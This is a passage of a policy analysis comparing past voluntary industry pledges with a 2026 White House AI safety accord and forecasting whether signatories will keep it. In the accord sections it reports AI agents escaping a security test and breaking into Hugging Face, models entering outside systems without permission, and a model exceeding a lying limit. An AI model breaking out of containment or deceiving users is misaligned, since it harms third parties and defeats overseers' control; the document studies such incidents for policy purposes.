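| England's Responsibility Deal, 2011 | Possible compulsory targets | Firms chose from a list | Firms | None | Often unclear | Little | No lasting fall in salt intake |
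| US online advertising code, 2000 | A privacy law | Specific duties | TRUSTe, with no sign of audits | Possible FTC action | Opt-outs often failed, members left | Unknown | Unknown |
| Do Not Track, 2012 | A privacy law | No agreed meaning | Nobody | Possible FTC action | Few firms honoured the signal | None evident | None evident |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | Possible EU rules | Vague, then 128 measures | Firms and the Commission | Little until 2025 | Patchy | Unknown | Unknown |
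| INPO, 1979 | None | Graded inspections | INPO and visiting peers | Higher premiums, peer pressure | Most sites earn top grades | Likely, size unknown | Fewer shutdowns and radiation accidents |
| FINRA, 2007 | None, since the law delegates power | Binding rules | FINRA, under the SEC | Fines, suspensions and bars | About 7% of advisers had misconduct records | Unknown | Repeat misconduct continues |
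| White House AI commitments, 2023 | None | Mostly vague | No official body | None | 53% publicly shown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Seoul AI commitments, 2024 | None | Publish a framework, content left to firms | No official body | None until 2026 | 12 firms published, 6 did not | Unknown | Unknown |

Compliance is a poor guide to how a pledge does on the other two tests, as the food companies and Bear Stearns showed. Additionality is unknown in most cases because Responsible Care was the only scheme whose members researchers could compare with similar companies outside it.

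### A precise target for each company

Even the slowest car makers met the braking target, probably in part because each company had to meet it individually and could not rely on its competitors. European car makers shared a single emissions target and missed it, although it was equally exact and the Commission published their progress every year.

Even a separate numerical target for each company may not be enough to make a pledge hold, because a company that writes its own target usually also decides what it applies to. xAI set a limit on how often a model could lie, then decided that the limit did not cover a model that exceeded it.

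Companies probably accept exact targets more readily when they already know how to meet them. Car makers were selling automatic brakes before they signed the pledge, and 3M had announced more than five years before the PFOA programme that it would stop making the chemical. Some of the apparent benefit of precise targets may therefore be due to the low cost of meeting them.

A precise target can also be too easy. In their review for the RSPB, McCarthy and Morling scored the ambition of a scheme's targets separately from whether companies met them. They had enough information to score ambition for 30% of their 161 schemes. Of these, 78% scored low, meaning the targets required no more than business as usual or were too weak to achieve the government's goal.

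### Outside monitoring with published results

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the EPA and promised to police themselves. These plants were more likely to keep that promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law. Regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch, so the closely watched plants may have differed in other ways too.

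An analysis by Darnall and Sides, described in EPOnline's *Study* (2008), also supports outside checks. They pooled nine earlier studies of American environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. Firms outside the programmes improved more than participants, and the gap was widest where companies monitored themselves. Darnall suggested that some non-participants had set harder goals. Adverse selection could also explain part of the gap.

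Monitoring has to measure the result a pledge is meant to achieve. Outside auditors made no discernible difference to emissions under Responsible Care, probably because they checked management systems rather than emissions. Companies' own figures can also mislead. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, describes a US government registry of greenhouse gas cuts in which companies reported reductions while their emissions rose. A company could do this by reporting a project that saved 10,000 tons at one plant and leaving out an increase of 30,000 tons elsewhere. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) avoided this problem in their study of the EPA's 33/50 programme by using the emissions figures that the law required plants to report.

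The PFOA programme had weaker monitoring. According to the EPA, companies without figures for 2000 could use the nearest year they had as a baseline, and some used more than one year. In 2006 the EPA also began work on adding PFOA to the Toxics Release Inventory to help monitor the programme, but the chemical was not added until 2020, several years after the programme ended. Publication is not always necessary, though, since INPO shows its grades only to people inside the industry.

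A government can reward companies for making a pledge by monitoring them less, but this is the wrong reward if close scrutiny is what makes companies keep their promises. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of firms that joined the EPA's 33/50 program. The EPA offered the same reward to members of Performance Track. Its inspector general later found that many members had not met their commitments, and that some had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector.

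### Penalties and the cost of leaving

Neither the braking pledge nor the PFOA programme had a penalty of its own, but car makers risked bad publicity and chemical companies risked lawsuits. These outside pressures raised the loss from a breach (S in the first section's condition), so the pledges did not need their own penalties.

Penalties seem more useful when companies face little outside pressure. Lenox's comparison of trade associations, for example, linked expulsion with avoiding adverse selection, in which poor performers are more likely to join. In Chile, researchers attributed the success of negotiated environmental agreements to clear targets and deadlines, monitoring by trade associations, and sanctions. But Chile also had fairly strong environmental regulation, according to Coglianese and Nash, so sanctions were only one possible cause.

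Repeat misconduct is common among brokers despite FINRA's penalties, which shows the limits of punishment. The effect of a penalty that is never imposed is even harder to judge, because it may have deterred every serious breach or the enforcer may have been unwilling to use it. Either explanation could fit the $100,000 penalty in the cigarette code.

A penalty also works only on companies that stay. Lorillard could escape the cigarette code's penalty by resigning, whereas leaving INPO would be much harder. But car makers could have left the braking pledge with few consequences, and none did. No investment bank left the SEC's programme before the crisis either, but it still failed.

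The consequences of leaving a pledge matter most when the pledge becomes much more expensive to keep. For those consequences to deter a company, someone outside it has to be able to withhold something it needs, such as insurance or a licence. Even then, a company can weaken a pledge whose terms it controls, as AI developers have done by revising their safety frameworks.

### A lasting threat of legislation

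McCarthy and Morling provide the largest sample on this question. They scored each scheme 0, 0.5 or 1 on whether it met its targets, how ambitious those targets were, and what share of the industry joined, then averaged the available scores. Schemes under a threat of regulation averaged 0.40 and those running alongside regulations or financial incentives averaged 0.41, compared with 0.17 for the rest.

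The comparison is crude because McCarthy and Morling had information about these pressures for only 39% of the schemes. The remaining group mixes schemes that faced no threat with schemes whose circumstances nobody had recorded. They called the result only indicative.

Other reviews reach a similar conclusion. Coglianese and Nash judged that voluntary programmes work best when communities put pressure on companies and regulation is a real possibility. *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) covers films, video games, broadcast advertising, airline reservation systems and more recent digital platforms. It concludes that self-regulation combined with a credible threat of government regulation may give the best results, though it describes its sample as small and exploratory.

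The European emissions target failed despite the Commission's written threat. Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of punishment. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation*, a review of how to design such schemes, similarly concluded that monitoring without a direct threat may improve results more than the threat of regulation.

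These findings may be about different kinds of threat. A plant that promises to police itself to escape punishment gets most of what it wants once the regulator accepts the promise, but an industry trying to avoid a new law can still end up with that law if its members later break their word.

A pledge can also outlast the threat of legislation, as one did in the video game industry. American game companies introduced age ratings in 1994, after senators threatened legislation, and large retailers later promised to check buyers' ages. In 2000, 85% of the underage shoppers the FTC sent into stores bought a game rated for people aged 17 and over. By 2011, only 13% did. That June, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to children, which made similar laws much less likely. When the FTC tested stores again in 2012, the figure was still 13%. By then, checking ages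 was routine and cost retailers little, and the FTC was still publishing the results.

### Low cost or a commercial reward

Members of Responsible Care had much stronger financial reasons to prevent accidents than to cut routine pollution, and the evidence that the programme helped is better for accidents than for pollution.

Six AI companies had not published the safety frameworks they promised, even though publishing one costs very little, so low cost does not guarantee that a company will keep a pledge. Companies did keep their pledge to phase out PFOA, which required them to develop substitutes for a valuable product, although continuing to use PFOA could also have been expensive because of the lawsuits.

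Pledges that cost little to keep are also less likely to change what companies do. Companies in England's Responsibility Deal often promised what they were already doing, so they could comply at no extra cost. The cost of a pledge should therefore be a better predictor of whether companies comply than of whether they change their behavior.

Governments can offer tax rebates or lighter regulation in return for more ambitious promises, but among the energy programmes that Morgenstern and Pizer compared in Resources (2007), those with strong incentives did only slightly better than those with weak ones.

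Large rewards can also limit participation. Governments tend to set demanding entry requirements for the programmes that offer the most, so few companies join. Coglianese and Nash call this a "participation paradox". Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak, although hundreds of thousands of facilities could have taken part.

### A few companies with one reputation

The 26 utilities in INPO all knew that an accident at any plant could hurt the others. Nine cigarette manufacturers also shared a reputation, but they used their advertising code to protect it without clearly protecting smokers. The five investment banks depended on lenders' confidence in their industry, yet they did not police one another.

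A shared reputation gives companies a reason to appear safe, but it gives them a reason to be safe only if outsiders can see when they aren't. A reactor accident is hard to hide, whereas a smoker may fall ill decades after seeing a cigarette advertisement, and no one can trace the illness to that advertisement.

The share of an industry that joins may matter more than the number of companies that join. McCarthy and Morling found that schemes with higher participation were somewhat more likely to meet their targets, although the correlation was weak (0.24). In their hypothetical example, if half of an industry's equally polluting firms promise a 20% cut and four-fifths of those firms deliver it, the industry's pollution falls by only 8%.

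### How much difference good design makes

*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), the newest large review, pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes. It found that programmes with more rigorous internal governance did more to improve their participants' environmental and financial performance. Because the review assesses the quality of governance as a whole, it cannot show whether any one feature would work without the others.

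Even well-designed programmes may achieve little. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) treats a programme's total effect as the number of participants multiplied by the average effect on each. Both numbers are usually small. One of the more careful studies looked at factories certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside verification. On average, certified factories spent only one week less in breach of environmental law than other factories.

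McCarthy and Morling's results are also discouraging. Of the schemes they could assess on meeting targets, 64% scored low, meaning that they met no more than half their targets or that no more than half their members complied. Of the about 26 schemes with enough information to score on all three measures, only one avoided a low score.

An outcome within 10% of a target counted as meeting it, which made the scoring lenient in one respect. European car makers reached 152 grams against a target of 140, a gap of about 9%, so they could have passed even though they made less than three-quarters of the cut they had promised.

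### Why the evidence may mislead

The table lists famous cases rather than a representative sample, so it probably makes pledges look worse than they are. People remember the cigarette code and Bear Stearns partly because they ended badly. A pledge that works is less likely to lead to a congressional hearing or a book.

Formal evaluations may make voluntary schemes look more successful than they are. McCarthy and Morling found higher average scores for schemes with more published information, perhaps because successful schemes attract more detailed assessments. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, argues that poor data and self-selection have led people to overstate how well such programmes work.

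Pledges and laws also tend to coincide. Before the EPA launched 33/50, it had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals in the programme. Companies that cut their releases may have been keeping a promise, preparing for the new rules, or both. Crediting the pledge with the whole reduction would overstate its effect, but crediting only the law would be wrong if the pledge led companies to act several years before the law required it.

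The features of a good pledge also tend to occur together. The braking pledge, for example, combined company targets, published results, low cost and a commercial reward. Fifteen cases from such different industries are too few to show how much each feature contributed. The larger samples help, but most cover environmental programmes, where researchers can often measure pollution. Their results may not apply to harms that are harder to measure.

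### Comparing a pledge with the law that might have passed

A fair test compares a pledge with the law that a legislature would probably have passed, rather than with an ideal law, and considers when that law would have taken effect and how well officials would have enforced it. Laws can also fall short or come late. Britain's 2007 limits on food advertising and the EU's emissions law both achieved less than companies' compliance with them suggested. In the United States, NHTSA did not propose a braking rule until seven years after the car makers' pledge.

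Suppose a pledge prevents 20 injuries a year, starting immediately. A law would prevent 80 a year, but it would take effect only after five years and has a 50% chance of passing. The pledge reduces that chance to 20% and stays in place if the law fails.

The pledge prevents 100 injuries in its first five years. After that, the expected number prevented each year is 40 without the pledge (50% of 80) and 32 with it (20% of 80, plus 80% of 20). The pledge therefore leads to 8 more expected injuries a year, which cancel out the early gain about 17 years after the pledge began.

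Suppose companies would have prevented half of those 20 injuries without the pledge. The pledge's early gain falls to 50 and the yearly loss afterwards rises to 16, so the public is worse off after about eight years. A modest error in estimating additionality can change whether accepting the pledge was a good decision.

A pledge's effect on the chances of a law passing is usually the hardest number to estimate. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest pledges reduced support for stricter regulation in experiments, but the experiments do not show how many laws pledges have stopped. In some cases a law was already unlikely. When food companies made their 2006 pledge, for example, Congress had already taken away the FTC's main power to restrict advertising to children. Morgenstern and Pizer concluded in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that governments need mandatory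 programmes to achieve deep cuts in pollution.

### The features ranked by strength of evidence

This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence that each feature helps, which may differ from how much the feature helps. The order is a judgement, and the evidence differs little among the features in the middle.

1. Outside monitoring of results. Studies of many plants and programmes support it, as does the braking pledge. Checks of paperwork have a much weaker record.
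2. A lasting threat of legislation. The largest sample and several reviews favour it, but the comparisons are crude and some pledges have survived without it.
3. Low cost or a commercial reward. Many cases suggest that it improves compliance, but it also makes additionality less likely.
4. A precise target for each company. Both of the clearest successes had one, though those promises may also have been easier to keep than most.
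5. Costly exit. INPO and the cigarette code point in opposite directions in the way one would expect, but few cases test it.
6. A penalty that someone has used. It appears to help some trade associations, but the two clearest successes did without one.
7. Few companies sharing one reputation. It helped INPO, but small groups of cigarette makers and investment banks failed.

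## The September 2026 White House accord judged by the earlier cases

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to control the risks of their most capable AI models. Each company promised to hire an outside auditor and to make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The accord has no penalties or public enforcer, and the companies don't have to publish the audits. Judging by the earlier cases, they will probably take the inexpensive steps roughly on time, but they are unlikely to hold back a profitable model because an auditor finds a problem.

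### What the companies signed

Reports use two names for the accord. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), a wire report that quotes much of the text. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump, who also signed it, prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that day he ordered federal agencies to make the same change.

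Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they must keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team. It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
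3. An external auditor or evaluator. It makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board. It receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

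The main reason for the accord was a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside a security test. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before such incidents began, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An internal safety team does little good if executives can ignore it, so a board committee that hears from the team directly could make a real difference.

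Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had accepted the 2023 White House commitments. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). No Chinese developer signed either.

No agency has legal power to enforce the accord, and nobody can fine a company for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why he trusted the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The auditors report to the board committee, and the company does not have to show their findings to the government or the public.

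### The bill that failed the same day

The accord left existing law in place, so California's SB 53 and the EU's rules still apply to the developers they cover. But Congress was considering several bills, and on the day of the signing Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass one of them.

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Unlike the accord, it would have required developers to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

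Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much power to the board and the department, and that a federal law must also address the growing number of state laws. The senators never voted, so nobody knows how many supported the bill.

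The accord probably did not cause the bill to fail. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described Congress as lacking a consensus and the president as opposed to regulation. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations on a separate bill were stuck. But the accord gave opponents of legislation an alternative to point to. After the lunch, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any bill. Senators from tobacco states had used the cigarette code in much the same way in 1965.

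The companies had reason to take the threat of a law seriously. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a change many developers would welcome. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposing parties, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

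### The deadlines set in December

The September text had no dates. On 3 December, the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
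| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The promise on board meetings is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold them.

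The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, release three new models in 2027, receive the first report in 2028 and still meet every deadline.

### Outside monitoring, but of controls

Outside monitoring of results has the best evidence behind it of the seven features ranked in the previous section. The accord provides outside monitoring, but the auditors assess whether a company's controls work. They could do this by trying to make a model break out of a test environment, which would measure a result, or by confirming that the company has a written policy and a manager in charge of it. Auditors for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme mostly made the second kind of check, with no discernible effect on emissions.

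The company chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose one audit firm offers a six-month audit with full access to the company's models for $4 million, and another offers to read the company's policies in three weeks for $200,000. Either would satisfy the accord. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a professional auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Auditors would gain business from such rules, but the concern is fair.

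Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. These include common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The accord has a version of this duty, but the company's own board decides whether a fix is good enough.

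Some results would be fairly easy to publish, such as how often a company's models entered outside systems without permission. Anthropic has reported four such cases, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Mascellino. These disclosures do not show which company is safest, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents. An auditor using the same method at all six companies could produce a fair comparison, like the yearly table of car makers' braking systems.

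### A stronger threat of legislation from January

The threat of a law was modest in September and has grown since. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump could still veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law will probably need his support or many Republican votes until his term ends in January 2029.

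Congress can also pressure the companies without passing a law. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected hearings and subpoenas. A committee that subpoenaed the audit reports could learn what the accord lets companies keep private.

Some signatories have asked for legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework that would build on state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It later backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators into their development process. A company that wants such a law has less reason to fear one, so the threat of legislation may do little to make it keep the accord, though it may still fear a stricter law.

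### Cheap steps and expensive ones

The signatories can comply with most of the steps that have deadlines without changing much, as many companies did under England's Responsibility Deal. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are listed on stock exchanges that already require independent board committees, and several signatories already have safety teams and use outside evaluators.

The December deadlines apply to each company separately, unlike the European car makers' collective target. The accord's content is much less precise than its dates, because each company writes its own "minimum internal standards". A company could write that a model must not reach the internet during a dangerous test, or only that staff will "consider appropriate restrictions".

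The accord costs a developer the most when fixing a serious problem delays a release. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $150 million a week, and the auditor finds a flaw that takes eight weeks to fix. Waiting costs $1.2 billion (C). Fixing the flaw first is worth $300 million to the company (B), because it avoids some incidents and keeps customers' trust. If the company releases the model anyway, there is a 10% chance that outsiders learn about the ignored warning, which would cost it $3 billion in lawsuits and lost contracts. The left side of the earlier condition for keeping a pledge is then $0.3 billion + (0.1 × $3 billion), or $0.6 billion, which is only half of C, so the company releases the model without waiting for the fix.

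If the company had to publish the audit, the chance of exposure might rise to 60%. The left side would then be 0.3 + (0.6 × 3), or $2.1 billion, so the company would wait even if a rival's release raised the cost of delay to $2 billion. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a duty to publish could change a company's decision without any fine.

Releasing the model before resolving its problems might not even break the accord, because the companies promised to resolve problems promptly but did not promise to delay release until then.

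Competition puts pressure on signatories not to wait. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), and Microsoft and Amazon are free to move ahead while a signatory waits. Investors add to the pressure. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Senator Brian Schatz, a sponsor of Warner's bill, doubted that companies nearing "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put restraint ahead of profit.

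Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would postpone its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But neither company was responding to a critical audit under the accord.

### Leaving the accord, and the courts

A company that left the accord would not lose its insurance or its licence, as it might if it left INPO or FINRA. Leaving might still anger the president, which could hurt its business. In June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic's latest models over cybersecurity concerns, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). But the administration has not tied any such measure to the accord, and a threat that depends on one president's wishes may not last.

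The accord also has no penalty that anyone could use, but investigations and lawsuits could partly take its place, as lawsuits did in the phase-out of PFOA:

- The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).
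- California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026).
- OpenAI also faces a class action over the break-in under a California law on computer fraud. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

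Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. These cases are at an early stage, and OpenAI could win those against it. Courts also usually act after the harm is done, and a company may regard a settlement as a cost of doing business.

The FTC inquiry could affect the accord more directly. If either company settles and accepts an order against misrepresenting its safety practices, a false claim to have followed the accord could lead to a fine, much as happened to Google in 2012. Even without an order, the FTC can act against deceptive claims about AI. It can more easily charge a company that says an auditor has approved its controls than one that says only that it takes safety seriously.

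Lawsuits may also make the audits worse. A report that describes a serious flaw could become evidence against the company, so its lawyers may prefer an auditor who answers only narrow questions.

### Six companies, one reputation

Few companies signed the accord, and they partly share a reputation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the developers were "moving together as one". When one developer's agents break into another company's systems, lawmakers propose rules for all developers, so each signatory has some reason to press the others to behave.

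They may find that hard to do. The utilities in INPO rarely compete for each other's customers and can all see each plant's grade, whereas AI developers compete intensely and the accord does not require them to share their audits. Nvidia also sells chips to many of the other developers, so it could lose business by criticising them. This feature had the weakest evidence in the ranking and adds little to the case for the accord.

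### Flexibility, liability or a standards body

The administration thinks self-regulation will protect the public without slowing American companies in their race with China. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility". A good argument for flexibility is that a detailed law could soon be out of date. Johnson said technical progress had already made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left questions unanswered.

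Critics want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for "robust legal liability" and regulation, and said the public bears the costs of the race between developers. Hawley, a Republican, also supports liability legislation and mandatory testing before release. Liability leaves companies free to choose their safety methods, which answers part of the argument for flexibility. It works less well for a catastrophe so large that the company could not pay for the damage.

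BBB National Programs takes a position between these two. Discussing an earlier voluntary scheme for testing models, it argued in June that accountability requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation as well as cooperation with the government. It has an interest in the matter because it runs self-regulatory programmes, including the American food companies' pledge on advertising to children. That pledge had published rules and an outside monitor, but most of the advertised food was still unhealthy seven years later.

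Some AI executives have proposed going further than the accord. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an American-led standards body, based on FINRA, to test advanced models. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to Rubio-Licht. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies. Musk has proposed that developers, including several in China, test one another's models.

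Unlike the accord, a body like FINRA would have penalties and serious consequences for leaving, but only if Congress made membership compulsory. Without compulsory membership, an AI standards body could publish useful tests, but a developer that failed them could resign. Musk's proposal is closer to INPO's peer inspections. It would require competitors to show each other unreleased products, and offshore oil companies were unwilling to share even far less than that. Outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would avoid that problem, and they could check results as well as paperwork.

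### What is likely to happen

These forecasts assume that Congress does not require audits, that no FTC order covers the companies' safety claims, and that no AI disaster far worse than the Hugging Face break-in occurs. The percentages are judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Promise | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | At least five of the six companies say by 31 January 2027 that they have done so | 90% |
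| Set minimum internal standards | At least five say by 28 February 2027 that they have them | 85% |
| Have the controls independently assessed | No more than two publish an auditor's full findings by 30 September 2027 | 85% |
| Fix the problems that auditors find | No company publicly delays a release by a month or more because of an external audit by the end of 2027 | 80% |

The first two promises are easy to keep and have deadlines, and a company that missed one would stand out. But six AI companies failed to publish the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, so one or two companies may be late this time. The companies will probably also hold most of the board meetings, though outsiders may learn little about them.

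The last two forecasts follow from the lack of any duty to publish and from what companies lose by delaying a release. They cover only what the public can see. If a company quietly fixed a serious problem before release, the accord would be working better than it appeared.

A new law or an FTC order would change the outlook, especially if it required companies to publish their audits. A serious accident could also change it, as Three Mile Island did for the nuclear industry.

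If two or more companies have not named an auditor by the end of March 2027, the accord is weaker than this forecast assumes, because they will have failed to keep even an easy promise with a deadline. The best evidence that the forecast is too pessimistic would be a signatory publishing a critical audit and holding back a model until it has fixed the problem, while a competitor releases its own model.
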